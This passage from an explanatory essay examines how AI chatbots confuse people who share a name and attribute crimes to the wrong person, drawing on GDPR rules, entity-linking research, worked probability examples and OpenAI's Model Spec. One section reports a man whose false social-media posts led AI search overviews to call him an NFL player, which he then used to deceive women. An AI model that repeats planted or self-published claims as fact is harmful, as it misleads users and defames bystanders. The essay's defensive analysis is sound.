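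Checking damaging claims against sources when the model answers, as the Munich court proposed, doesn't require anyone to complain first. Holmen's case is encouraging because the murder story disappeared once ChatGPT could search the web. But a search could also make things worse for the caretaker by turning up reports of the arson trial. The check must therefore confirm who the sources describe as well as whether they support the claim, and for a role swap like Hood's, it must also confirm what that person did.

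An identity note is a short statement that two people are different, such as "Edrik Vansholme, the caretaker in Lower Quenby, is not the man of that name who went to prison for arson." Google's overviews later included similar warnings about Ashley MacIsaac and the Munich publisher. A note works well when both people are real and users often confuse them. It would not help Holmen, who has no known double. Because a note can also spread the accusation, as in MacIsaac's case, it is better to keep it hidden unless an answer would otherwise mention the crime.

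All of these methods except the source check require the company to store something about the person who complained. The GDPR also limits companies to the personal data they need. A town and an occupation would usually be enough to separate the Vansholmes, so the company has no reason to keep a copy of the caretaker's passport.

For most complaints about namesakes, a rule against the specific claim, supported by an identity note, seems the best choice. Blocking the whole name is easier to justify as an emergency measure for the few days it takes to investigate a serious accusation.

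### Proving which namesake is asking

A company that receives a correction request has to work out who sent it. Article 12(6) of the GDPR allows the company to ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about the sender's identity. Under Article 11, if the company can show that it cannot tell which data is about the sender, the rights to correction and erasure do not apply unless the sender provides enough information to identify that data.

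The company needs evidence that connects the sender to one set of facts and separates him from the other. A passport, the usual proof of identity, is not enough, because the caretaker's and the arsonist's both show the name Edrik Vansholme. A letter from the school would link the caretaker to his job. His date of birth would help if the court records include the arsonist's, but a news report may give only an age and a town. The caretaker also can't point out the difference if he has never heard of the other man.

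The arsonist could also pretend to be the caretaker and ask the company to remove the conviction. A company that checks only the name on a passport might agree. It would be safer to compare the evidence with the source of the claim and then correct only answers about the caretaker. A false request would then gain the arsonist very little, because answers about the man from Marrowgate would stay the same. Blocking the name would hide his conviction, as he wanted.

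Holmen, by contrast, needed to show that the murders never happened, and an official certificate of his clean criminal record would be more useful for that than proof of identity. He did not need to show which Arve Hjalmar Holmen he was, because ChatGPT had described his own town and family.

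## How can a system work out who is meant, and how sure it should be?

A model asked about Edrik Vansholme usually has only the question, what it learned in training and any search results to go on, whereas a company that receives a correction request can ask the sender for documents.

Researchers studied this problem long before chatbots existed. Some built systems for entity linking, which means matching a mention to an entry in a list. Others had no list, so their systems grouped pages by person. A chatbot may not do either explicitly, but it has to make the same decisions.

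### Recognising the name

*Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (Pons, Bilalli and Queralt, 2025) divides entity linking into three steps. The system finds the names in a text, lists the entries each name could refer to, and chooses one. Some systems also check whether the right entry is missing from the list.

Finding the name is easy in a question like "Who is Edrik Vansholme?", but it can be hard in a longer text. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One is the surname Adomite, which is close to the mineral adamite. They put the names into pairs of short sentences that could describe either a person or a thing, such as a text about finding "traces of" Adomite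 at a work site. They then asked twelve models to pick out the personal information. The table shows the share of names that five of the models recognised.

| Model | 200 popular first names | All ambiguous names | Names resembling minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 12% |
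| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 10% |

People also struggled with the names that models often missed. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised 66% of a sample of these names, compared with 97% of common names. Adding a hint about unusual names and a similar example to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 95%, but a developer would have to discover the weakness before writing such a hint. Newer models generally recognised more of the names than older ones.

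This test measures whether a model recognizes that a name refers to a person, not whether it identifies which person. The two problems could be connected. A model that mistakes a witness called Adomite for a substance might attribute what the witness did to somebody else in the story, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

### Listing and ranking the candidates

The list of candidates needs to include the right person, even if it also includes many wrong ones. Pons and colleagues used ten candidates for each name. Even a perfect choice from those candidates would have scored only about 80 to 94 out of 100 on their ten tests, because the right entry was sometimes missing.

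Many systems build the list of candidates by counting how often links with a given text, such as "Michael Jordan", lead to each Wikipedia page. This favours famous people and leaves out anyone without a page, so a system that handles questions about private people also has to search more widely.

*mimeo* (2026) describes a program that collects an expert's public work. The program first runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name fits several notable people. If so, the user picks one, or the program stops if no user is there to ask. This keeps it from combining the work of an economist with that of a basketball coach who has the same name. Because the check looks for notable people, it could easily miss a school caretaker who also has that name.

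The system then compares each candidate with the context. Pons and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and a knowledge graph, a database that sorts its entries into categories and subcategories. Suppose a text about the MTV awards mentions "Justin", and the candidates are Justin Timberlake, Justin Bieber and Justin Trudeau. The program finds the narrowest category that covers all three and prompts the model to choose which of its subcategories fits the mention. If the model chooses "musician", the program drops Trudeau. Once the remaining candidates belong to the same category, the program gives the model a short Wikipedia description of each and prompts it to choose one. The process took 2.2 rounds on average.

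With the knowledge graph, GPT-3.5 achieved 81.1% of the best possible score, compared with 75.4% when it chose directly from the candidates' names. ReFinED, a system trained specially for the task, reached 82.6%. The study first appeared in 2024, and newer models need less help. In the tests by Polat and colleagues, these models did well just by choosing from a list of short descriptions.

But a better model can't fix every error. Pons and colleagues examined all 21 mistakes their program made on two of the smaller tests. The model caused twelve, and GPT-4 got eight of those right. Another five came from ambiguous texts, such as a sentence about a popular "Justin" on MTV and Twitter, which fits both Timberlake and Bieber. The program returned one of them anyway, because it always gave an answer.

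### Deciding that nobody on the list fits

The right person may not be on the list of candidates. The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020) gives the example of Scott Young, a cricketer for the Stenhousemuir club who had no Wikipedia page, although other people called Scott Young did.

The survey describes four ways to decide whether a person is unlisted. A system can treat the person as unlisted if it finds no candidates, or if the best candidate scores below some minimum. It can include "unlisted" among the options it ranks. Or its developers can train a second program to accept or reject the top candidate.

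*USFD at KBP 2011* (2012) describes an early system that tried requiring a minimum score for the best candidate, and also a minimum gap between the top two scores. If the top score was too low or the gap too small, the system labelled the person unlisted. But a low score suggests that nobody on the list fits, while a small gap suggests that two people fit about equally well, so a chatbot should treat the two cases differently. It may have nothing to say about an unlisted caretaker, but if two listed people fit, it could describe both or ask which one the user means.

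Many later systems had no such check. According to *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025), every leading entity linker except ReFinED assumed that the right entry was always available. Tests can hide this weakness. *Learn to Not Link* (2023) found that ignoring unlisted entities in a test makes accuracy look higher than it is.

In *It's All About the Confidence*, Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026) asked a language model two questions about names in historical texts, first whether any candidate matched exactly, and only then which one. Compared with asking a single question, this raised the score from 0.49 to 0.56 for German and from 0.59 to 0.65 for French in old newspapers, where 43% of the mentions were unlisted. But it lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.47 for English and from 0.64 to 0.57 for French in scholarly commentaries, where only 2.4% were unlisted. Results were mixed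 on a third collection, where 26% were unlisted.

The extra question seems to help most when many people are unlisted, and it can make a system reject good matches when few are. Queries about neighbours and job applicants are probably more like the newspapers than the commentaries, because most private people aren't on any list.

Polat and colleagues also let their models answer "None of the candidates". They distinguished a person who has no entry from one whose entry the search missed, and concentrated on the second case, where another search could find the entry. The usual scoring method counts every "none" as an error, but when they gave credit for correct ones, a simple word-matching search combined with a language model scored 90.7 out of 100.

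### Sorting pages by person

If there is no list of known people, a system can work out from the pages themselves how many people they describe. Bagga and Baldwin did this in 1998 with newspaper articles that mentioned a John Smith. Their system compared the words in the articles and ignored their order, which is called a "bag of words" approach. Articles with similar words probably concerned the same John Smith.

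Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine (2007), in *The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation*, turned this task into a contest called Web People Search. They took 30 names from Wikipedia, the US census and a conference's participants, and downloaded up to 100 top search results for each. Human annotators then sorted the pages by person. The organisers told them to be conservative and to rely on objective facts, such as occupations and dates in a person's life. The scoring excluded pages that did not contain enough information.

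The average name referred to about 46 people. The name William Dickson referred to 91, while every page for Dekang Lin was about the same man. The organisers had expected less variety, since the practice names they had given teams averaged about 11 people each.

Sixteen teams entered the contest, which scored them on purity and inverse purity, the two measures that Sakata and colleagues later used to test how well models tell apart people who share a name. The best team scored 0.78 on the two measures combined. Putting every page in its own group, and so never deciding that two pages concerned the same person, scored 0.61, which beat nine of the teams. Putting all the pages about a name in one group scored 0.40, with a purity of 0.29.

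Artiles and colleagues also reported a version of the score that gave more weight to keeping each person's pages together. They reasoned that a reader can discard a few wrong pages more easily than collect the right ones from many piles. On this version, putting all the pages in one pile scored 0.58, compared with 0.52 for putting each page in its own pile.

That reasoning suits a list of links but not an AI overview, which combines the pages before anyone reads them. In summaries about living people, treating two people as one should count as a worse error than splitting one person into two.

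### How the B-cubed score works

The second contest ranked its systems with a different measure, *B-cubed*, as Artiles (2008) explained to participants in *Table of results of the clustering task*. B-cubed scores each page separately and then averages the scores. A page's *precision* is the share of pages in its pile, including itself, that are about the same person. Its *recall* is the share of all pages about that person that are in its pile.

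Suppose a search for "Edrik Vansholme" returns three pages about the caretaker and two about the arsonist, and a system puts all five in one pile. Each page about the caretaker has a precision of 3/5, and each page about the arsonist has a precision of 2/5. The average is:

(3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.52

Recall is 1, because no page is separated from the others about the same man.

If the system puts every page in its own pile instead, precision is 1. Recall is 1/3 for each page about the caretaker and 1/2 for each page about the arsonist, which averages 0.40.

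Precision and recall usually combine into one score in the same way as purity and inverse purity. This gives 0.68 for the single pile and 0.57 for the five separate ones. The system that merged a caretaker with an arsonist gets the higher score, even though it made the more dangerous mistake. A developer can correct for this by weighting precision more heavily. The general formula is:

F = 1 / (α / precision + (1 − α) / recall)

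The usual score sets α to 0.5. With α at 0.8, the single pile scores 0.58 and the separate piles score 0.77.

B-cubed and purity both use the page as the unit, but one page can mention several namesakes. The annotators found pages about relatives, such as an Edward Fox and an Edward Fox Jr., and lists of books by different authors with the same name. They put such pages in more than one group. A system that writes biographies must also decide whom each statement on the page describes.

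### Using a clue to compare the candidates

Once a system has its candidates, it needs to decide how likely each one is. *Bayes' rule* combines how likely each candidate was before a clue with how well the clue fits:

P(c | e) = P(c) × P(e | c) / Σ P(c′) × P(e | c′)

Here c is a candidate and e is the clue. P(c) is the *prior*, the probability before the system considers the clue that the user means this candidate. P(e | c) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the user would give this clue if they meant that candidate. The denominator sums over all the candidates so that the final probabilities add up to 1.

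Suppose a user asks whether Halvane Prewick has ever been in prison. The model has information about a novelist and a convicted fraudster with that name. Based on the name alone, it assigns a 70% chance that the user means the novelist, 20% the fraudster and 10% someone else. The user adds that Prewick coaches at a local school. The novelist or the fraudster might do that, or the user might be mistaken, but both explanations are unlikely.

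| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of the clue | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| Fraudster | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| Someone unlisted | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.69 |

The three products add up to 0.029, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The novelist was the best guess before the clue, but the user now probably means a coach about whom the model has no information. A model that relied on fame would still describe the novelist.

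If the model had considered only the two known candidates, the clue would have made no difference, because it fits both equally badly. The novelist would have stayed 3.5 times as likely as the fraudster, with a probability of 78%. The model would have seemed fairly confident even though neither candidate fit what the user said.

The answer also depends on the prior for unlisted people. If it were 1% instead of 10%, with the rest divided between the novelist and the fraudster as before, the probability that the user meant someone unlisted would be 17% after the clue. A developer could set a higher prior for common names, which many private people share, and a lower one for very rare names. It would be better to base these priors on records of how often users turn out to mean an unlisted person than to guess them.

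If the user adds a second clue, that Prewick also runs the school's sports day, the model should not treat it as wholly new evidence, because a coach is quite likely to do that anyway. Multiplying by the full likelihood again would make the model too confident.

Whether the model should ask which person the user means depends on both the calculated probabilities and how much harm a mistake could cause. Even a 7% chance that the user means the fraudster may matter in a question about prison.

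### Telling the two kinds of doubt apart

A system can separate doubt about who is meant from doubt about the facts by having the model answer the same question several times, grouping the answers by the person they describe, and comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them.

Suppose a model answers "How old is Edrik Vansholme?" eight times and states each time which man it means. Four answers are about the caretaker, and all give his age as 52. The other four are about the arsonist and give his age as 38, 41, 44 and 47. The model is unsure which man the user means. It seems sure of the caretaker's age, but not of the arsonist's.

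*Entropy* measures this variation in bits. It is 0 if all the answers agree, 1 if two answers are equally common and 2 if four answers are equally common. The eight ages have a total entropy of 2 bits. Within the groups, the entropy is 0 for the caretaker and 2 for the arsonist, which averages 1 bit. The remaining 1 bit comes from doubt about which man the user means. If the user says that their Vansholme is the caretaker, the entropy falls to 0. If they say he is the arsonist, it is clear which man they mean, but the model still can't give a reliable age.

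Repeating the question can completely miss uncertainty about who is meant. If the arsonist is much better known, all eight answers may describe him, even if the user meant the caretaker. Someone unlisted would also never appear in the answers.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, avoid part of this problem by making the model consider different readings of the question. One language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US" for the question "Who is the president of this country?" The researchers add each clarification to the question in turn and collect the answers. They then divide the total entropy:

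H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

X is the question, Y is the answer and C is the clarification. The mutual information I(Y; C | X) measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, so a high value suggests that the question is ambiguous. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification, which comes mostly from gaps in the model's knowledge. In questions about people, each clarification would specify one person the name could refer to.

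The researchers tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions on many subjects. GPT-3.5 answered each version of a question ten times, and a model grouped answers that meant the same thing. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen ambiguous question a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing would result in an AUROC of 50%.

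| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Measuring the total entropy of the answers | 54.9% |
| Asking the model whether the question was ambiguous | 55.0% |
| Clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 67.1% |
| Clarifications by GPT-4 | 71.7% |
| Correct clarifications from the dataset | 89.8% |

The total entropy was barely better than guessing because it mixes the two kinds of doubt. The gap between the last two rows suggests that most of the remaining difficulty is in thinking of the right readings, which for names means finding the candidates. A model that has never come across the caretaker can't suggest him, so a developer would need to add a reading for "someone with this name whom the model doesn't know". The study used older models and did not focus on people's names, so its figures may not apply to a current chatbot's questions about namesakes.

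In their later work on historical texts, Santini and colleagues used confidence more simply. A small model scored how well each candidate matched the mention. The system accepted the best candidate if its score was high enough, and otherwise sent the case to a large language model. This saved computing power, but the results varied. On English newspapers, the system scored 0.69 with this shortcut and 0.72 when the large model checked every case. On one set of French newspapers, the shortcut did slightly better, at 0.66 against 0.65. A high matching score is therefore useful, but a system should not repeat an accusation about a living person on that basis alone.

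### Keeping a separate record for each person

These studies suggest a practical procedure for a model that answers from search results. It should keep a separate record for each possible person, note the source of every fact, and join two records only when their identifying details agree. A search for Edrik Vansholme might produce these three records:

| Record | Identifying details | Fact | Source |
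|---|---|---|---|
| A | Caretaker, Lower Quenby | Works at a primary school | School newsletter |
| B | Aged 43, Marrowgate | Served four years for arson | Court report |
| C | None | Won a darts tournament | List of winners |

The model has no good reason to merge any of these records, because A and B give different towns and C could belong to either man or to a third. If the user asks about the caretaker, the model should answer from record A alone. The conviction would appear in the answer only if the model had treated A and B as the same man.

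Programs that sort research papers by author make similar decisions. *LEAD* (2025) explains that they usually start by grouping all authors who share a surname and first initial. This is a good way to collect candidates, but the group will often contain several people. *RATE* (2026) gives a language model rules for dividing such a group. If two records show the same university or company, the model treats them as one author. If a record shows no employer, the model must keep it separate. The second rule would keep the darts player apart from the other two Vansholmes, because a missing employer does not count as a match.

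The first rule is riskier because it would merge two namesakes who work at the same university and split one researcher who changes jobs. How much a matching detail proves depends on how many people share it. An unusual job in a small village proves much more than "lives in London". Even a full date of birth is not always enough to identify someone with a common name, as matching records from the 2012 US presidential election showed.

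Different dates of birth are a strong reason to keep two records apart, unless one date is a typing error. Different towns are a weaker reason, because people move. The arsonist could have left Marrowgate after prison and become the caretaker in Lower Quenby, so the model should not claim that they are different men just because it has kept their records separate.

A model can also merge two records through a third. Suppose the search turns up another page about an Edrik Vansholme, who is 43 and works as a caretaker, but the page doesn't mention his town. His job matches record A and his age matches record B. If the model joins the new page to both, it has merged A and B without comparing them. Before joining any records, it should check every detail in the combined record for conflicts. Here it should not join all three, because A and B list different towns.

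A model this cautious about joining records will sometimes leave out true facts. The caretaker may have won the darts tournament, and a landlord in Marrowgate may get an incomplete picture of the arsonist. But omitting a darts trophy does much less harm than attributing a prison sentence to the wrong person. A model can also mention a fact from an unmatched record if it makes clear that the fact may be about someone else.

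The procedure would probably have prevented the false summaries of Jeffery Battle and Ashley MacIsaac, because the identifying details did not match in either case. But none of the studies above tested the full procedure in a chatbot, so it is unclear how reliably a model would follow it.

### Why separate records do not prevent role swaps

The case of Ilsabet Corrowby, the court reporter, shows where this procedure falls short. A search for her name returns three articles about the poisoning trial. All three carry her byline, name the same newspaper and concern the same court, so the model correctly puts them in one record. It then adds "poisoned her business partner" to the record, citing one of the articles. The claim is false, even though the identifying details agree and the source is real.

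The model has identified the right woman and misread what she did, much as ChatGPT did with Brian Hood.

To catch this error, the model needs to record what each person did in the story as well as who they are. Corrowby's record should show that she reported on the trial, and a separate record should show that the defendant was convicted. Before the model states that someone committed a crime, it should find the sentence that supports the claim and check who its subject is, rather than rely on a byline appearing above the word "guilty". This is harder when the article uses pronouns or refers to "the accused", because the model has to work out who those words refer to.

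### When someone plants the evidence

So far, the sources have been accurate and the system has combined or misread them. But people can also publish false details about themselves or others, and a search may return those details.

In August 2026, US federal prosecutors announced charges against Daejon Labrayae Love, a 35-year-old from Oregon. They allege that he met women through dating apps, posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player or a wealthy property investor, and persuaded them to put money into nonexistent investments. Hong (2026) reports in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* that prosecutors identified 26 victims and losses of about $1.3 million. The NFL and the 49ers told investigators that neither had ever employed him. The reports do not describe a verdict on these allegations.

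Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. He had posted on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured 49ers receiver. Because of these false posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player", according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). He also reportedly posted screenshots of a Google AI overview that described him as a 49ers wide receiver, so an error caused by his false claim became further evidence for it.

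The reports mention no real player with whom Google confused Love, so this was not a conflation. But it exposes a weakness in joining records when their details agree. Love's profiles on three websites would have agreed about his name, team and position, but all three came from the same man. A system that counted them as three sources would have become more confident without any new evidence. The screenshot wasn't new evidence either, since it only repeated the posts' claims.

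Bayes' rule helps explain why such profiles are weak evidence. A real player and someone pretending to be one are both likely to say on Instagram that they play for the 49ers, so the post does little to distinguish them. The team's roster is much better evidence, because the team controls it and it should list every current player. A name missing from the roster is therefore a good reason to doubt the claim, while a caretaker's absence from the web means very little.

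Someone could exploit the same weakness to harm a namesake. A person with a grudge could publish a page claiming that Edrik Vansholme, the caretaker in Lower Quenby, served four years for arson. The page would match record A on name, job and town, and record B on the crime. A model that joined records whenever the details agreed would then treat the two men as one person. The arsonist could also cause the same error by creating a profile that gives the caretaker's job as his own.

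For a damaging claim, the model should therefore check who published each matching detail and whether the sources are independent. Several pages that copy one another should count as one source. A court record that gives the offender's age and address is better evidence than an anonymous page, and it could show that he lived in Marrowgate at the time. If the only page that connects the caretaker to the arson is anonymous, the model should keep the two records separate.

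## When should a model ask who is meant?

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether Edrik Vansholme, who has applied for a flat, has ever been to prison. The model has found two men with that name, a caretaker in Lower Quenby and an arsonist from Marrowgate, and it can't tell which of them applied. It could guess, describe both men, ask the landlord for more information, or leave prison out of its answer.

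### Four possible responses

Answering about the most likely person is the quickest response and often the best. Someone who asks which sport Michael Jordan played almost certainly means the basketball player, and a user who meant the scientist will notice the mistake and ask again. But a landlord who asks about a rental applicant may not notice that the answer describes the wrong person, because she doesn't know the applicant's history.

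The model could instead describe each man separately. This works if the landlord has an identifying detail to compare, such as the applicant's current address. It works badly for common names, since no reply could usefully describe the 46 people who shared the average name in the Web People Search contest. Anyone who asks about the caretaker would also learn that a man with his name is an arsonist, and a hurried reader may remember only the name and the crime.

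A clarifying question takes up some of the landlord's time, but her reply could remove the doubt before the model writes anything damaging.

The model can also decline to attribute the claim to anyone, for example by telling the landlord that it can't connect a conviction to her applicant. This is much narrower than refusing to discuss a name, as ChatGPT did with "David Mayer", because the model can still answer other questions. But if the applicant is the arsonist, the landlord won't learn about a conviction she wanted to know about.

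### A rule for when to answer

Let p be the probability that the likeliest candidate is the person the user means, L the cost of attributing the claim to the wrong person, and c the cost of asking. A model that answers will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is (1 − p) × L. If it asks and the reply settles the matter, the cost is c. It should therefore answer only when:

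(1 − p) × L < c

This is the same as requiring p > 1 − c / L. The table sets c at 1, so L is the number of unnecessary questions that would be as bad as one wrong attribution.

| Claim | L | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless fact, such as a favourite football team | 5 | 0.8 |
| Dismissal from a job | 50 | 0.98 |
| A criminal record | 500 | 0.998 |

These weights are illustrative and people will disagree about them, but the threshold for a criminal record stays high under any plausible values. Even if attributing a conviction to the wrong person were only as bad as asking 100 unnecessary questions, p would have to be above 0.99.

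No current method for estimating p can reliably distinguish 0.998 from 0.98, so for serious accusations a name alone is almost never enough to identify someone. The model should wait for identifying details that fit the person in the source and rule out the namesakes it knows about. It also has to allow for the possibility that the name refers to someone not among its candidates, or it will greatly overestimate p.

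The formula compares only two of the four responses. To compare all four, suppose there is a 90% chance that the landlord's applicant is the arsonist, and that the harm of missing a true conviction is 20. Suppose also that if the model describes both men, there is a 2% chance that the landlord attributes the conviction to the wrong one.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| State that the applicant went to prison | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |
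| Leave the conviction out | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Describe both men separately | 1 for the extra reading + 0.02 × 500 = 11 |
| Ask, if the reply settles the matter | 1 |

Guessing is the worst choice here, even though the guess would be right nine times out of ten. If the model can't ask, it should describe both men. But if the reader were more careless and had a 5% chance of picking the wrong man, describing both would have an expected loss of 26, and the model should leave the conviction out.

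### Who pays for the question and who pays for the mistake

Asking a question inconveniences the user, but a wrong accusation usually harms someone else. In this case the caretaker loses the flat, though he takes no part in the conversation and may never find out about it.

A developer who considers only the user will therefore build a model that asks too rarely. Suppose that of the 500 units of harm, 5 fall on the landlord, who loses a good tenant, and 495 on the caretaker. At p = 0.95, the expected harm to the landlord from a guess is 0.25, which is less than the inconvenience of answering a question. A landlord who rates the chatbot's answers might prefer the model that guesses, even though the expected harm to the caretaker is almost 25.

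Asking also affects more people than answering wrongly does. If 1,000 users ask about the same name and p is 0.998, asking every time inconveniences all 1,000, while answering every time produces about two false accusations. The rule treats these outcomes as equally bad. Someone who thinks that no number of small annoyances can justify a false accusation would want a higher threshold.

### Why "which town?" can be better than "which one?"

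The calculation so far assumes that a question will identify who is meant. Many questions don't, because the user can't answer them or the answer doesn't distinguish between the candidates.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, proposed a way to compare questions before asking any of them. They used an idea from decision theory called the expected value of perfect information. In simplified notation, the value of a question q is:

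V(q) = Σ P(a | q) × U(a)

Here a is a possible answer, P(a | q) is the probability of getting that answer, and U(a) is how useful it would be. The sum runs over all possible answers. A question is therefore valuable if it is likely to get a useful answer.

"Learning to Ask Good Questions" (Rao and Daumé III, 2018) uses the example of a person who asks an online forum for help with Ubuntu. Asking which version they have is a good question, because they can probably find out and the solution depends on it. Asking who made their wifi card would get an answer that doesn't help. Asking whether they have one exact version, down to the kernel number, is too narrow, because a "no" would leave nearly every possibility open.

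In the landlord's case, an answer is useful if it reduces the expected harm. If she can't answer the model's question, the model can still describe both men, with an expected harm of 11. If it asks "Which Edrik Vansholme do you mean?", she will probably reply "the one who applied for my flat", which is true but doesn't help. If there is a 20% chance that her reply settles the matter, asking reduces the expected harm by 0.2 × 11, or 2.2. She can answer "Which town does he live in?" from the application form. If that question has a 90% chance of settling the matter, it reduces the expected harm by 9.9. Both questions take her about the same effort.

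The model should first compare its candidates, then ask about a detail that differs between them and that the user probably knows. A town is not always the best choice, since the two Harold Newsteads both worked in Camberwell. Asking "Is he the 43-year-old from Marrowgate?" has the same weakness as asking about the exact Ubuntu version, because a user who answers "no" might mean the caretaker or somebody the model has never come across.

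Rao and Daumé tested their method on about 77,000 posts from three technical forums, each with a question that another user had asked and the answer it received. For a new post, their program found ten similar posts, took the questions people had asked there as candidates, and ranked them by expected value. Ten technical experts judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts per post. The program's ranking matched the experts' judgments better than the simpler methods did.

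The experts rarely chose the same question as the best one. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.87 when a match meant only that one expert's favourite was acceptable to the other. On half the posts, both experts accepted more than three of the ten questions. A model probably doesn't need to find the best question about Vansholme either, since asking about his town, age or employer might all work.

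### Do models ask at the right time?

Chatbots have often guessed when they should have asked. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) give the example of a question about "football" that GPT-4 and Gemini both answered by assuming one meaning of the word. They suspect that training on human preferences is the cause. Raters usually see one reply at a time, so a complete answer based on a guess looks better to them than a question, whose benefit appears only after the user responds.

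Their solution was to judge each clarifying question by the final answers it led to. For each training question, they simulated one user for every accepted answer, each wanting a different one. One model proposed clarifying questions, another replied as each user, and a third gave the final answers. The training favoured the clarifying questions that led to the most correct answers, but it favoured answering directly when that did just as well as asking.

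Three small models were tested on 1,960 factual questions that people had typed into Google. The scores below, from 0 to 100, show how well the answers matched what the different users wanted.

| Model | Always answers directly | Always asks first | Chooses whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

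The new training also produced better questions. Models that always asked scored 4 to 6 points higher with it than with training on ordinary ratings of single replies.

Asking even helped with questions that human annotators considered unambiguous, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Some of that improvement may come from the simulated users, which were given the correct answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. A landlord asking whether an applicant has been to prison couldn't give such hints, because she doesn't know the answer.

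The models did less well at deciding whether to ask. Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 56% of the test questions, close to the 60% that annotators had marked as ambiguous, but it often chose the wrong ones. Its decisions matched the annotators' labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. A separate model trained only to decide when to ask matched them 59% of the time, though it led to slightly worse answers overall. Agreement with the labels is an imperfect measure, because asking only helps if the model can use the reply.

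Other models were just as poor at recognising ambiguous questions. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on a sample from its set of about 12,000 questions, which covers eight kinds of ambiguity. ChatGPT did best, correctly judging whether a question was ambiguous 54.25% of the time on average, when random guessing would score 50%. It reached 57.38% when the prompt told it to analyse the question first. The smaller models tended to call most questions ambiguous, including clear ones, so a chatbot that relied on their judgments would have asked for clarification far too often.

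One of the eight categories includes both ordinary words with two meanings and shared names such as Abe Lincoln. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, scored 72% in this category when the prompt included two examples, while ChatGPT scored 58.75%.

Human judges found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. CLAMBER examined 400 of the unhelpful ones and found that most of those about ambiguous words and names either were too vague, as "Which one do you mean?" would be, or asked for something the user had already said.

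All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much better at using context to match names to people, so these percentages probably understate their ability. The experiments also tested general knowledge, so they don't show how often a current chatbot would question a landlord about an applicant. But models may still guess too often if their developers train them on ratings of single replies.

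On this evidence, models can learn to ask helpful questions, but the hardest part is deciding when a question is necessary, and the models did this badly. The training method also weights all wrong answers equally, whether they concern a football team or a prison sentence. A developer could correct this by penalising false accusations more heavily, much as a larger L does in the cost rule.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

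OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, listed several kinds of risk. One was that a model misunderstands its task, and the remedies included asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". Another was that a model understands its task but makes a mistake carrying it out, such as sharing false and damaging information about a person. The remedies for that included avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

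Confusing two people who share a name fits both descriptions, because the model misunderstands whom the user means and so spreads false information. The list does not mention namesakes. A developer who followed it might have treated the arson claim as a factual error and tried to improve the model's knowledge, when having the model ask about the applicant's town would have worked better.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version includes a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also asks models to be truthful about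 their uncertainty and to consider the circumstances of the people their work affects. That last principle gives OpenAI a reason to count the harm to the caretaker as well as the inconvenience to the landlord.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares two versions of the spec. He summarises its advice on ambiguous requests as saying that the model should cover the possible meanings if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary. When two people share a name, covering the possible meanings amounts to describing each person separately. This is reasonable for two athletes, but for an accusation it is often worse than asking who is meant. The advice in this summary is general and doesn't specify how sure a model should be about someone's identity before attributing a crime to them.

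Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A question about a tenant who shares a name with a criminal would be more useful, because the user's wish for a quick answer conflicts with the interests of someone outside the conversation.

These documents describe how models should behave, but actual models can fall short. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

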